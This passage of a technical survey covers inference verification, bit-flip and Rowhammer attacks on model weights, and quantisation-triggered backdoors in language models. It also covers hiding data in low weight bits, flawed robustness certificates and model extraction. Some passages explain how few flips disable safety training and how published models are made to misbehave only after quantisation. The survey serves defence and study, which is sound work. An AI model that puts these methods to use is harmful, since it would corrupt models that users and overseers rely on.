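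Such an environment is usually too small for a large language model, so AFTune checks a few layers at a time. During a normal run, the provider stores the activations at the boundaries between blocks of layers and sends their hashes to the customer. The customer later chooses some blocks, and the trusted environment recalculates them and compares the results within a tolerance. Because the provider sends the hashes before it knows which blocks the customer will choose, it can't limit its cheating to blocks that won't be checked. If the provider tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks and the customer checks 10, the chance of detection is about 65%.

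AFTune also covers fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a customer's data. Recording the hashes made training Qwen3-14B take 11% to 28% longer, depending on block size.

Jin and colleagues then looked for the smallest changes to the stored activations that would alter a model's output. With 16-bit BF16 numbers, these changes were often no larger, or only slightly larger, than the ordinary difference between two honest runs. In those cases, no threshold could catch the attack without also rejecting many honest runs. With 32-bit numbers, the differences between honest runs were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller and stayed well below the smallest harmful change in every setting. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend 32-bit arithmetic as the minimum for checking inference. Harmful changes to the weights during fine-tuning were easier to detect, even in BF16.

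The attack on activations is hard in practice because the provider would have to solve an optimisation problem for each input while the customer waits. Jin and colleagues treat this as an obstacle rather than a guarantee of security, since a provider could have more time for some requests.

DiFR works with BF16 because it tests for deviations that affect many tokens. A provider that quantises a model to save money causes small deviations in every answer, and these add up over thousands of tokens. If a provider changes one close choice in one important answer, the average over a batch will hardly change.

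### Setting an acceptance threshold

An acceptance threshold has to be high enough to accept honest runs and low enough to catch the deviations that matter to the user. Calibration should therefore start with honest runs on every type of hardware and software the user would accept. A safety factor is advisable because a small sample will miss the largest honest differences, and Yao and colleagues used a factor of 3. In the MarginGate experiments described earlier, the threshold calculated from sample prompts was too low.

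The false-alarm rate also depends on the number of checks. If each operator exceeds its threshold in one honest run out of 10,000, and the operators fail independently, a network with 5,000 operators will cause a false alarm in 39% of honest runs. The verifier should measure the false-alarm rate for complete runs, on inputs not used for calibration.

Accepting more kinds of hardware makes small deviations harder to detect, as the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B show. Separate thresholds for each type of GPU would be tighter, but the provider would have to declare its hardware before the run.

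Someone also has to decide which differences count as honest. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B with another widely used software package, the results differed from the reference about as much as results from 8-bit storage did. They left that package out of their main calibration because including it would have hidden the shortcut they wanted to detect. For everyday use, they suggest a simpler procedure in which the user takes one trusted set-up, introduces the largest deviation they would tolerate, and sets the threshold at that level.

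Tests on honest runs don't show how much damage an attacker can do below the threshold. To measure this, the verifier can search for errors that just pass the check and see how far they move the scores. The search should try to promote the runner-up, which is the easiest answer for an attacker to promote. If these errors can narrow the gap between two scores by 0.77 points, any answer with a smaller margin is open to manipulation. The verifier can count these answers and require 32-bit arithmetic or deterministic kernels if there are too many. The differences that the check allows can also carry hidden information. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that checking reduced the amount a model with 30 billion weights could leak this way to less than 0.5% of the original amount.

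## Protecting the weights from chosen changes

TAO and DiFR check a provider's run against a trusted copy of the weights, so they can't detect a change already in that copy, whether an attacker made it in the computer's memory or before publishing the model. Networks tolerate most changes to their weights, so a harmful change can be hard to notice. An attacker can find and flip one of the few bits that matter, or change many weights by amounts so small that they look like rounding errors.

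### Two bits of the same weight

The 16-bit floating-point format FP16 has a sign bit, 5 exponent bits and 10 mantissa bits. A weight of 0.01 is about 1.28 × 2^−7. FP16 adds 15 to the exponent before storing it, so the exponent bits hold 8, or 01000 in binary. Flipping the first of these bits gives 11000, or 24, which represents 2^9. The weight becomes 1.28 × 512, or about 655, which is 65,536 times its original value. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit of the original weight would change it by less than 0.00001.

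Flipping the top exponent bit of an FP16 weight of 0.01 raises it to about 655, while flipping its lowest mantissa bit changes it by about 0.000008. If the input to this weight is 0.5, the first flip shifts the neuron's sum by about 328 and the second by about 0.000004. Every FP16 weight between −1 and 1 has a 0 in its top exponent bit, so flipping that bit always makes the weight much larger in magnitude.

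Flipping one bit of a weight stored as an 8-bit integer changes it by at most 128 steps, so an attacker has to choose the weight as well as the bit. The random-flip trials on OPT-125M described earlier suggested that about 180 bits among 680 million would ruin the model if flipped. A random flip has about a 1 in 4 million chance of hitting one of them, but an attacker who knows where they are needs only one flip. A low failure rate in random trials therefore doesn't show that a model can withstand a chosen flip.

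### Flipping bits in a GPU

In 2019, Rakin, He and Fan used gradients, which estimate how strongly each weight affects the network's errors, to search for the most damaging bits to flip. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) reports that 13 flips chosen this way reduced the accuracy of the image network ResNet-18 from 69.8% to 0.1%.

An attacker also needs a way to flip the bits. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses one row of memory so often that charge leaks from neighbouring rows and flips bits there, even if those rows belong to another user.

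In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first such attack on the memory of a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. They hammered four sections of its memory, called banks, and found eight bits that flipped. They used four of these bits against five image networks with FP16 weights. For each pair of bit and network, they made 50 attempts, moving the weights in memory by a random distance each time so that the flip hit a different weight. The table shows the lowest ImageNet accuracy in those attempts for two of the bits.

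| Network | Undamaged | Top exponent bit flipped | Middle mantissa bit flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.64% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.12% | 72.20% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.02% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.10% | 69.84% |

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so random guessing would score 0.1%. The mantissa flip changed a weight by at most a sixteenth of its value, and even the worst of 50 such changes barely affected accuracy.

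The attack didn't have to target a particular weight. When it flipped the exponent bit, eight attempts were enough to destroy over 99% of the accuracy on average. None of the eight flips lined up with the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, so the damage to 32-bit networks was limited. The same hammering flipped no bits on an A100 data-centre GPU or a laptop RTX 3080.

A year later, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found a much more intense way to hammer. With error correction off, it flipped between 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte on four types of workstation GPU, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. It caused no flips on the GPUs they tested with GDDR6X, newer GDDR6 or HBM, the memory used in data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100.

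### One bit in a language model

Karamat and colleagues cite a 2024 attack, GenBFA, that reduced the accuracy of an 8-bit Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights from 67.3% to 0% by flipping three bits. Researchers once expected redundancy to protect language models, since they have far more weights than image networks.

Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, searched for the most damaging single bit in each of seven language models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights, considering only flips that kept the weight within its layer's normal range. With BF16 weights, one flip reduced every model's score to zero on both a knowledge test and a sentiment test. That is worse than guessing, probably because the damaged models no longer gave answers in a valid form. When the search was limited to 8-bit integer weights, a single flip succeeded in 11 of 14 cases. These were the best results of three searches,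 each measured on 100 examples. In BF16, the search found between 8 and 53 bits per model that could each push the knowledge score below chance.

Some models are easier to damage than others. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, used five search methods to select 64 bits per method in each of three models, then simulated every flip separately. AttentionBreaker was the most damaging method. On Mistral-7B, 62 of its 64 bits at least halved the accuracy on a multiple-choice test. On Gemma-2-2B, none of its bits had that effect, but another method found three that did. Wang and colleagues suspect that the difference comes partly from unusually large activations, like those in the one-bit collapses described earlier.

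On Llama-2-7B, only one of AttentionBreaker's bits halved the accuracy, although 61 raised the perplexity above 1,000. Accuracy alone can understate the damage, because the questions had four options and a ruined model that guesses would still get about 25% right, more than half the undamaged model's 47.1%.

Wang and colleagues also flipped the same positions in models that answer questions about pictures and contain one of these language models. They didn't search for new positions, although further training may have changed the weights. All 64 AttentionBreaker bits from Llama-2-7B at least halved the accuracy of all three picture models built on it. Many flips made a model give the same output, often a blank line, to most questions, which a user would soon notice.

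Other attacks are harder to notice. In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) changed a model's answers to selected questions with fewer than 50 flips, and affected other answers much less than earlier attacks did. In their illustration, the model names William Henry Harrison as the first US president and still answers unrelated questions correctly. They also cite PrisonBreak, which disabled a model's safety training with fewer than 25 flips.

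*Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that flipping even one bit can make a model write harmful replies. Its evidence is weaker, because the description of the experiment mentions units of 500 bit flips and doesn't make clear which results come from a single flip.

| Attack | What the attacker must know | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|
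| GPUHammer | Which memory cells flip, but not the network's weights | A program on the same GPU, error correction off, and influence over where the victim's weights go |
| SBFA | All the weights, and some sample questions | One particular bit |
| TFL | All the weights, and the questions to corrupt | Up to 50 particular bits, from a program on the same machine |
| Wang and colleagues | Which public model the product is based on | One particular bit |

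An attacker who knows which bit to change must also be able to flip it. GPUHammer could flip only about one bit in 500 million, while GPUThor could flip one in 75,000 on the same type of GPU. An attacker has better odds than these rates if there are dozens of suitable bits to choose from and the attacker has some influence over where the weights are stored.

### How this differs from a fault in a cipher

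In the RSA example in the first section, almost any error in one half of the calculation revealed a secret prime. Repairing the hardware afterwards doesn't help, because the attacker already has the key. In a network, most bit flips have no effect, so the attacker has to find the right one. That flip reveals no secret, but it changes the network's behaviour until someone reloads the weights.

The remedies also differ, because a signer can verify each signature before sending it, but no comparable equation shows whether a network's answer is right. A network's calculations are approximate, but its stored weights are fixed data, so two unaltered copies are identical in every bit. Anyone checking the weights can therefore require an exact match instead of setting an acceptance threshold.

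### Behaviour that appears only after rounding

Checking that a model exactly matches the published file does not protect users if the publisher is the attacker. Many people quantise a downloaded language model, rounding its weights so that it fits on their own computer. A dishonest publisher can prepare a model that behaves well as published but badly once quantised.

This is possible because rounding turns every value in an interval into the same integer. With a step of 1/127, every weight between about 0.2953 and 0.3031 becomes 38. The publisher can move the weight anywhere in that interval without changing the quantised model. Across billions of weights, these small changes are enough to make the original model behave differently from the quantised one.

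In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira, Vero and colleagues started with a model trained to write insecure code, then retrained it to write secure code while keeping every weight within its interval. The full-precision model became safe, but its quantised version was still the insecure one. No weight moved by more than the width of its interval, but as with the 10,000 small errors in the first section, errors in a chosen direction add up much faster than random ones.

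Their method relied on simple rounding rules, for which anyone can calculate the intervals exactly. GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers, often uses a more complex method that adjusts its scaling to a whole block of weights. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) instead estimated the intervals from the rounding errors, and the estimates were accurate enough. The table shows the share of code completions in which an automatic checker found no security flaw.

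| Model and quantised format | Original model | Attacked, full precision | Attacked, quantised |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-3b, 8-bit | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8% |
| Phi-2, 8-bit | 78.2% | 98.0% | 18.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit GGUF | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |

At full precision, all three attacked models looked safer than the originals, which could attract users. Their general ability hardly changed. Llama-3.1-8B scored 65.9% on a broad knowledge test before the attack, 65.7% after it, and 64.6% once quantised.

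The same technique worked for other behaviours. One quantised Llama model mentioned McDonald's in 86.9% of its answers, compared with 0.6% at full precision. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, harmful requests succeeded 10.3% of the time with the original model, 0% with the attacked model at full precision, and 75% after quantisation. A single published file could also target nine GGUF formats at once, and the share of completions with secure code ranged from 11.3% to 44.4% depending on the format.

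The publisher must be able to train the model and predict which quantisation methods people will use, but doesn't need access to their computers. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) develops the training method further and makes the same assumptions.

A different attack starts from a clean model and tampers with the quantisation software. Normally, a weight of 38.1 steps is rounded to 38. Rounding it up to 39 is less accurate, but the error is still less than one step. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, chose the rounding directions so that adding a small pattern to a picture would make the network give a particular wrong answer. On the image network VGG-16, this worked every time and lowered accuracy on pictures without the pattern by 0.8%. In a preliminary test, 4-bit weights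 left much more room for such manipulation than 8-bit ones, because their steps are larger.

### Data in the lowest bits

Error tolerance also leaves room in the weights for unrelated data. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit of a BF16 weight changes its value by less than 1%. Someone who replaces that bit in each of 8 billion weights can store a gigabyte of other data without making the file larger.

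Karamat and colleagues use this space to protect image transformers from bit flips. They set the lowest bit of every weight so that the weight contains an even number of 1s. A single flip makes the number odd, and the software then replaces the damaged weight with zero. Accuracy stayed above 85% with up to 2 flips per 100,000 bits. An attacker can evade this check by flipping two bits of the same weight, because the number of 1s stays even.

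The same space could hold a stolen document or part of a malicious program. The network would give nearly the same answers, so testing it would reveal little, and encrypted data would look like ordinary random digits. But the hidden data can't do anything until the recipient extracts it with a separate program. Rounding the weights to a coarser format, or overwriting their lowest bits with random ones, destroys the data with little loss of accuracy.

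### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory, or ECC, stores check bits with the data. On the A6000, one check byte covers 16 bytes, which lets the hardware correct one wrong bit in that group and detect two. This stops GPUHammer, but in Lin and colleagues' tests, ECC used 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. *GPUBreach* (2026) uses Rowhammer to take over the tables that control access to GPU memory, and assumes that some users leave ECC off to avoid this overhead.

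ECC is no longer sufficient on the A6000. With ECC on, GPUThor caused 94 uncorrectable errors in four memory banks. Each one crashed the GPU, about once per hour of hammering. In another case, three bits flipped in the same group, and the hardware treated this as a single error and flipped a fourth bit that had been correct. Lin and colleagues used both kinds of error to gain full control of the host computer. They didn't attack a neural network, but someone who can write anywhere in GPU memory can change any weight directly.

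They recommend stronger error correction and memory that counts how often a program accesses each row, but both would need new hardware. In the meantime, an administrator can watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors. Customers can also avoid sharing memory banks with other customers by renting a whole GPU or using NVIDIA's option to divide the memory between users. Either choice prevents another customer from using GPUHammer to change their weights, but doesn't stop an untrusted program that they run on their own GPU.

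### Checksums, hashes and range limits

A checksum can be as simple as the sum of all the weights. This sum catches most random bit flips, but an attacker can raise one weight by 64 steps and lower another by 64, which leaves the sum unchanged. A cryptographic hash catches both random and chosen changes, because nobody knows how to find a second set of weights with the same hash.

The hash has to cover the weights in memory, since Rowhammer doesn't change the file on disk. Hashing billions of weights takes time, so an operator can check them only at intervals, and a flipped bit can do harm until the next check. The operator must also keep the reference hash out of the attacker's reach.

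Range limits need less computation. The software records the largest weight in each layer and rejects or cuts off anything beyond it. This would catch a weight that jumps from 0.01 to 655, but SBFA is designed to stay within the limits. For example, flipping the sign of 0.5 gives −0.5, which is normal in a layer whose weights range from −1 to 1. For 8-bit integers, a limit may exclude little or nothing, because every flipped value still lies between −128 and 127.

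The rotation of Liu and Chen, described earlier, makes a model harder to ruin but doesn't reveal that someone has changed it.

### Detecting and repairing damage

An operator can test what the weights produce instead of reading them all. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) runs a fixed test input through the model after each user's request and compares the final internal values with a stored reference. The method was tested on ten models, with 500,000 random single-bit flips on each. With a test input of 200 tokens, the check caught between 91.1% and 99.8% of the flips and slowed the models by 1.0% to 7.7%. The flips it missed were mostly in the lowest bits and didn't noticeably change the perplexity. It also caught every attempt in tests of two published attacks that use 5 to 25 flips to disable safety training.

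The comparison has to be exact, so the test needs the fixed order of addition described earlier to avoid false alarms. Karamat and colleagues add that a fixed input may leave parts of the network inactive, so an attacker who knows the input could look for bits it doesn't test.

Tahmasivand and colleagues argue that less frequent checks would also be safe because Rowhammer is slow, citing GPUHammer, which took about 30 hours per memory bank. But much of that time goes into finding bits that flip, which the attacker can do in advance. In GPUThor's attack with ECC on, the search took four days and the final stage took less than two minutes.

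After detecting a fault, LM-Fix can recalculate up to 50 damaged weights per layer from stored reference data, which takes up 1.9% to 5% of the model's memory. Recalculating the weights was more than 100 times as fast as reloading the model.

BitFlipScope, a tool by Karamat and colleagues, finds the damaged part of a model. If the operator has a clean copy, the tool compares the two models' internal values to locate the faulty layer, then uses hashes to find the changed weights. Restoring those weights returned the model to its original accuracy in every test.

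Without a clean copy, the tool slightly raises or lowers each layer block's contribution to the result and looks for a block with an unusually strong effect on the model's errors. Switching that block off repairs much of the damage, because the network tolerates a missing block better than a corrupted one. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 61% to 3.2% after one flip and recovered to 51%. The method is useful in an emergency, but the repaired model is still clearly worse.

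### Testing and re-rounding the quantised model

None of these checks detects a model that its publisher prepared to misbehave after quantisation. ECC protects whatever weights the user loads, and a hash confirms that they match the harmful file. The user has to test the quantised file that will run, separately for each format. A general knowledge test isn't enough, as the scores of Llama-3.1-8B show, so the tests have to cover the behaviour that matters, such as the security of the code the model writes.

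Adding a little random noise to the weights before quantising them can remove the hidden behaviour. The noise pushes some weights into neighbouring intervals, disrupting the pattern the publisher arranged, but has little effect on the model's ordinary abilities. Egashira and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 restored the original level of code security in Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen2.5-3B needed 0.001, which noticeably harmed the Llama model, so users have to find the right amount for each model by experiment. Chen and colleagues point out that changing the quantisation method can also defeat such attacks. But a publisher can prepare for several methods at once, so the user should still test the result.

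Neither remedy works if the quantisation software itself is malicious, because it can set the final rounding after the user has added noise. Ordinary tests will probably miss the attack because they don't contain the pattern that triggers it. If the method gives the same result every time, a user can quantise the original model again with a trusted copy of the software and compare the two files bit by bit. The same comparison shows whether someone who shares quantised versions of other people's models has altered them.

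## Testing a defence that relies on computational error

Networks tolerate small errors, and some attacks on them depend on precise numbers. A developer might therefore add errors large enough to make the attack fail but too small to change the network's answers. Researchers have tried this against adversarial inputs, which an attacker alters slightly to make the network answer wrongly, and against model extraction, in which an attacker works out the network's weights from its answers.

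Many defences that rely on computational error did well in their first tests and then failed against an attacker who knew about them. The attacker can average out the errors or measure on a scale where they hardly matter.

### Multipliers that make mistakes

*Defensive Approximation* (Guesmi, Baklouti and colleagues, 2020) proposed running image networks on chips whose multipliers produce errors. Multiplying two mantissas in binary means adding many rows of bits, which the circuit does with full adders. Each full adder adds two bits, A and B, and a carry from a neighbouring position, then outputs the total, from 0 to 3, as a sum bit and a new carry.

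The inexact adder ignores the incoming carry and copies B to the sum output and A to the carry output. For A = 1, B = 0 and no incoming carry, the total should be 1, but the outputs represent 2. The total is off by one for four of the eight possible inputs and correct for the rest. Exponents are still computed exactly, because errors there could ruin the network.

The same inputs always produce the same error. In 100 million simulated multiplications, the inexact product was larger in absolute value than the exact one 96% of the time, and the errors grew with the size of the numbers. The simpler circuit also saves up to half the energy.

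Guesmi and colleagues put these multipliers into the convolution layers of two small image networks without retraining them. Accuracy fell from 97.93% to 97.67% on MNIST and from 81% to 80% on CIFAR-10. They then attacked the networks with altered pictures, and every attack in the table succeeded every time against the exact networks. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded against the inexact networks, using pictures made either on the exact network or on a substitute that the attacker trained to imitate the inexact one.

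| Attack | MNIST, made on exact network | CIFAR-10, made on exact network | MNIST, made on substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one gradient step) | 12% | 38% | 22% |
| PGD (many gradient steps) | 28% | 31% | 0% |
| C&W (smallest possible change) | 1% | 17% | 0% |
| HSJ (uses only the predicted labels) | 2% | 12% | 0% |

These attackers did not know about the inexact multipliers. The rates for C&W are low because it looks for the smallest change that works. The wrong answer therefore wins by a tiny margin on the exact network, and almost any error in the scores can reverse that result. An attacker who made slightly larger changes would probably have succeeded more often.

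Guesmi and colleagues also tested an attacker with full access to the inexact network. They used only two attacks and a limited number of pictures, because simulating the multiplier was so slow that one adversarial picture took five to six days. Both attacks still succeeded but needed larger changes to the pictures. The length of the change (the square root of the summed squares over all pixels) rose by 1.23 on average for C&W and 5.12 for another attack, DeepFool.

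Their explanation is that the errors make the network more confident. With the errors, the leading answer was ahead by more than 0.8 in probability for 74.5% of 1,000 pictures of digits, compared with less than 20% on the exact network. But higher probabilities don't always make an answer harder to change. For example, scores of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Tripling the scores to 6 and 3 gives 0.95 and 0.05, but the same change to the picture still makes the two answers equally likely. Since the multiplier enlarges most products, some of the extra confidence may come from this kind of scaling.

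An extended version, *Defending with Errors* (Guesmi, Alouani and colleagues, 2022), adds a larger network and reports up to 90% resilience to PGD, even when the attacker has full access. PGD follows gradients, so this figure depends on whether the gradients gave the attack a useful direction.

### Hidden gradients

A gradient shows how much each pixel affects the scores. An attacker uses it to change all the pixels at once in the direction that favours a wrong answer. Rounding makes the gradient useless because a rounding function, like a staircase, is flat almost everywhere. Its slope there is zero, so the attacker has no direction to follow.

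Suppose a defence rounds a pixel x to the nearest tenth, and the lead of "fox" over "cat" is 5 times the rounded pixel minus 2.2. A pixel of 0.43 becomes 0.4, so "cat" wins by 0.2 and the gradient is zero. The attacker can calculate the gradient ignoring the rounding, which gives a slope of 5, and raise the pixel. At 0.46 it rounds to 0.5, and "fox" wins by 0.3. Without the defence, the attacker would have had to raise the pixel to just above 0.44, so the rounding hid the gradient but made the network only slightly harder to fool.

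Random noise hides gradients too, but an attacker can average it away. If the true slope is 1 and each measurement has noise with a standard deviation of 10, a single measurement has the wrong sign 46% of the time. The average of 10,000 measurements has a standard deviation of 0.1 and almost never has the wrong sign.

In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recent defences and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly by substituting smooth functions and averaging over noise. *Quantum-Enhanced Adversarial Robustness in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) advises against hidden gradients as a main defence because they only obscure a network's weakness.

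The same substitution applies to inexact multipliers. An attacker can run the inexact network to get its scores, then use ordinary multiplication to calculate the gradient. This avoids following the jumps in the inexact multiplier's output, which can mislead an attack that uses the network's own gradients.

### Recent tests of quantisation and noise

Quantisation to 8 bits gave no protection in *AERIAL* (2026), which attacked networks that classify recordings of brain activity. Under attack, two 8-bit versions of one network scored 22.57% and 22.52%, compared with 22.83% for the full-precision network. Attacks prepared on the full-precision network worked almost equally well on the 8-bit versions, and the full-precision and 8-bit gradients pointed in nearly the same direction, so quantisation had not hidden the gradient.

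Coarser quantisation is a limited defence. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) found that 2-bit and 4-bit networks kept more of their accuracy than 32-bit ones when an attacker changed the pixels very slightly. They had no such advantage against adversarial patches, which heavily change one area of a picture, and patches made on a 32-bit network also fooled them. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) states that attacks prepared on a full-precision model are often more successful against heavily quantised models than against unquantised ones.

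Stronger attacks also reduced the apparent benefit of *QShield* (2026), a randomised defence that combines an image network with a simulated quantum circuit. The first tests used 10-step attacks, which were far from converging on MNIST. Under 100-step attacks and attacks prepared on versions without randomness, the defended networks still outperformed an ordinary one, but by only 2.7 percentage points on MNIST and 7.2 on CIFAR-10. An attack that maximised the margin of the wrong answer was much weaker than one based on the network's usual training loss, so a tester who used only the margin attack would have overrated the defence.

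*QShield* also warns against treating the time an attack takes in a simulator as robustness. The warning applies to Guesmi and colleagues' test, where an attack took five or six days per picture, because a real chip would run fast. Better simulators also help. *Exploring DNN Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks Using Approximate Multipliers* (2024) adds attacks to a simulator that can handle networks as large as ResNet-50 in a feasible time.

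### Noise with a proof

Randomised smoothing is a noise defence that works even if the attacker knows everything about it. The user runs the network many times, each time adding fresh noise to every pixel from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and takes the most frequent answer.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 how far an attacker would have to change the picture to alter that answer. If the most frequent answer has a probability of at least p_A and every other answer has at most p_B, no change shorter than

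R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter it. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal random number stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.64. For a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, this allows the attacker to change one value by 0.64, or every value by about 3 of 255 brightness steps.

The proof works because a small change to the picture barely changes the distribution of noisy pictures. A change of length 0.3 moves the distribution's centre by 0.6 standard deviations. In the worst case, this lowers the probability of the leading answer from 0.9 to Φ(1.28 − 0.6), or about 0.75, which is still a majority. At a length of 0.64, the worst-case probability is 0.5.

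The user can only estimate p_A, which limits the radius. If all 1,000 runs agree, the user can say with 99.9% confidence that p_A is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 1.2. If all 100,000 runs agreed, the radius would rise only to about 1.9. The network also has to cope with heavy noise, so developers usually train it on noisy pictures and accept some loss of accuracy.

As with noise flooding, the noise must not depend on the data. Inexact multipliers don't meet this condition, because their errors are a fixed function of the numbers they multiply.

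### When rounding breaks a certificate

A certificate such as this radius is a statement about real numbers, but computers calculate with rounded ones. Rounding can make the certificate wrong even for a network with a single linear layer. Suppose the network computes the score x + y − 1 and its answer depends on the sign. The point (1, 1) has a score of 1, and the distance to the nearest point with a different answer is 1/√2, or about 0.7071. A program that keeps two decimals rounds √2 to 1.41, divides 1 by 1.41, and certifies a radius of 0.71. An attacker can then change the answer by moving the point 0.709, which is within the certified radius.

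Sound rounding fixes this by always rounding in the safe direction. The program rounds √2 up to 1.42 and the quotient down to 0.70, so the result is slightly too cautious but never wrong. For longer calculations, interval arithmetic does the same if the program rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

In 2021, Jia and Rinard exploited floating-point errors to find adversarial inputs for networks that a verifier had certified as robust. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) attacks several kinds of robustness certificate in the same way and shows how to repair them with interval arithmetic for linear models and for methods that calculate the radius exactly. It leaves other verifiers to future work. The certified ranges that keep polynomial activations from overflowing must also account for floating-point error.

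Randomised smoothing has a less obvious weakness, because rounding can leave a trace of the original picture in the noisy one. Suppose a program produces noise only in multiples of 0.01. The third decimal place of a pixel then stays the same when noise is added, so it is always 0 for a pixel of 0.300 and always 5 for a pixel of 0.305. A dishonest developer could build a network that reads this digit and answers "cat" for 0 and "fox" for 5. Every run on a picture with the 0.300 pixel gives "cat", so the formula certifies a large radius, but changing that pixel by 0.005 turns every answer into "fox".

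Real floating-point noise is much finer but leaves similar traces. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) describes several simple ways to build networks that receive false robustness certificates for chosen inputs.

One remedy puts the pixels and the noise on the same grid. If both are multiples of 0.005, the program can add them as integers without rounding error, and the last digit no longer reveals the original pixel. The result is the same as adding exact noise and then rounding to the grid. The proof still applies because it holds for any network, and the rounding can count as the network's first layer. The program still has to draw the rounded noise with the right probabilities. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* provides a sound method for this that adds negligible computation for images.

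### Working out the weights from exact answers

Private inference can hide a network's weights during a calculation, but the answers still reveal information about them. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) compares extracting the weights to recovering a cipher's key from the encryptions of chosen messages. Unlike ciphers, neural networks are not designed to resist this kind of attack.

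Their attack uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear except where a neuron switches on or off. Suppose the hidden network is

f(x, y) = 2 × ReLU(4x − 2y − 2) + ReLU(x + 2y + 5).

The attacker asks for the outputs at x = 0, 0.5 and 1, with y = 0, and gets 5, 5.5 and 10. On a straight line, the middle value would be 7.5, so a neuron must switch somewhere between x = 0 and x = 1. The attacker then measures a slope of 1 at the left end and 9 at the right. The lines 5 + x and 1 + 9x cross at x = 0.5, which is the switching point.

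Crossing this point changes the slope in the x direction by 8, from 1 to 9, and the slope in the y direction by −4, from 2 to −2. The second neuron contributes equally on both sides, so the changes come from the first. They are therefore in the same ratio as its weights, 4 and −2. The scale of the weights doesn't matter, because doubling a neuron's weights and halving the factor that multiplies its output leaves the network's output the same.

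The attacker still has to find out on which side the neuron is active, because 2 × ReLU(−4x + 2y + 2) would cause the same changes in slope. Carlini and colleagues' general method for this takes time that grows exponentially with the number of neurons in a layer. Canales-Martínez, Shamir and others presented a polynomial-time method in 2024. Their widely quoted time of 30 minutes on a 256-core computer, for a network with eight hidden layers, covers only this step and not the recovery of the weight ratios, according to *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024).

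Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can calculate its outputs and repeat the procedure on the next layer. Carlini and colleagues extracted a digit classifier with 100,480 weights in under an hour, using about 3 million queries. The copy's outputs differed from the original's by at most about 0.00000004.

### How much precision the attack needs

The attacker has to measure slopes over tiny steps to avoid crossing a second switching point. The differences between outputs are then tiny too, so Carlini and colleagues assumed 64-bit arithmetic and unrounded outputs. Even then, the first layer's weights were accurate only to about one part in a million. The error grew about a hundredfold in the second layer, which could make the third impossible to recover. They solved this by using further queries to refine each layer's weights before attacking the next.

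According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), these attacks do not apply to its own targets, which are larger convolutional networks that use 16-bit numbers. Many commercial models also use 16-bit numbers, so the low precision that makes their answers hard to reproduce also protects them against these attacks.

Rounding a model's outputs is an old defence. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) found that rounding probabilities to two or three decimals weakened an early attack on simple models, but the attack still did far better than an attack that used only labels.

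*Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, a student report from MIT by Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja, tested rounding against Carlini and colleagues' attack. Without meaningful rounding, the attack succeeded on 8 of 9 small networks. When outputs were rounded to multiples of about 5 × 10^−10, it succeeded on none, although the rounding changed the outputs by only about one part in 10 billion. Quantising the weights to 16 bits did not stop the attack, because the network still returned precise outputs for the slightly changed weights.

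### Measuring with larger steps

Rounding destroys small differences between outputs, but not large ones. In the network above, the true outputs at x = 1 and x = 1.0001 are 10 and 10.0009. Rounded to one decimal, both are 10.0, which suggests a slope of 0. The outputs at x = 1 and x = 2 are 10 and 19, which gives the correct slope of 9. Rounding to one decimal shifts each output by at most 0.05, so a slope calculated over a step of length 1 is off by at most 0.1.

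Noman and colleagues' adapted attack lengthens each step until the output has changed by about 64 rounding units, provided no neuron switches state along the way. The table shows how many networks the attack extracted out of the three tested at each size.

| Outputs rounded to multiples of | 10 hidden neurons | 20 hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^−10 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 × 10^−6 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 × 10^−6 | 3 | 2 |
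| 3 × 10^−5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 × 10^−4 or coarser | 0 | 0 |

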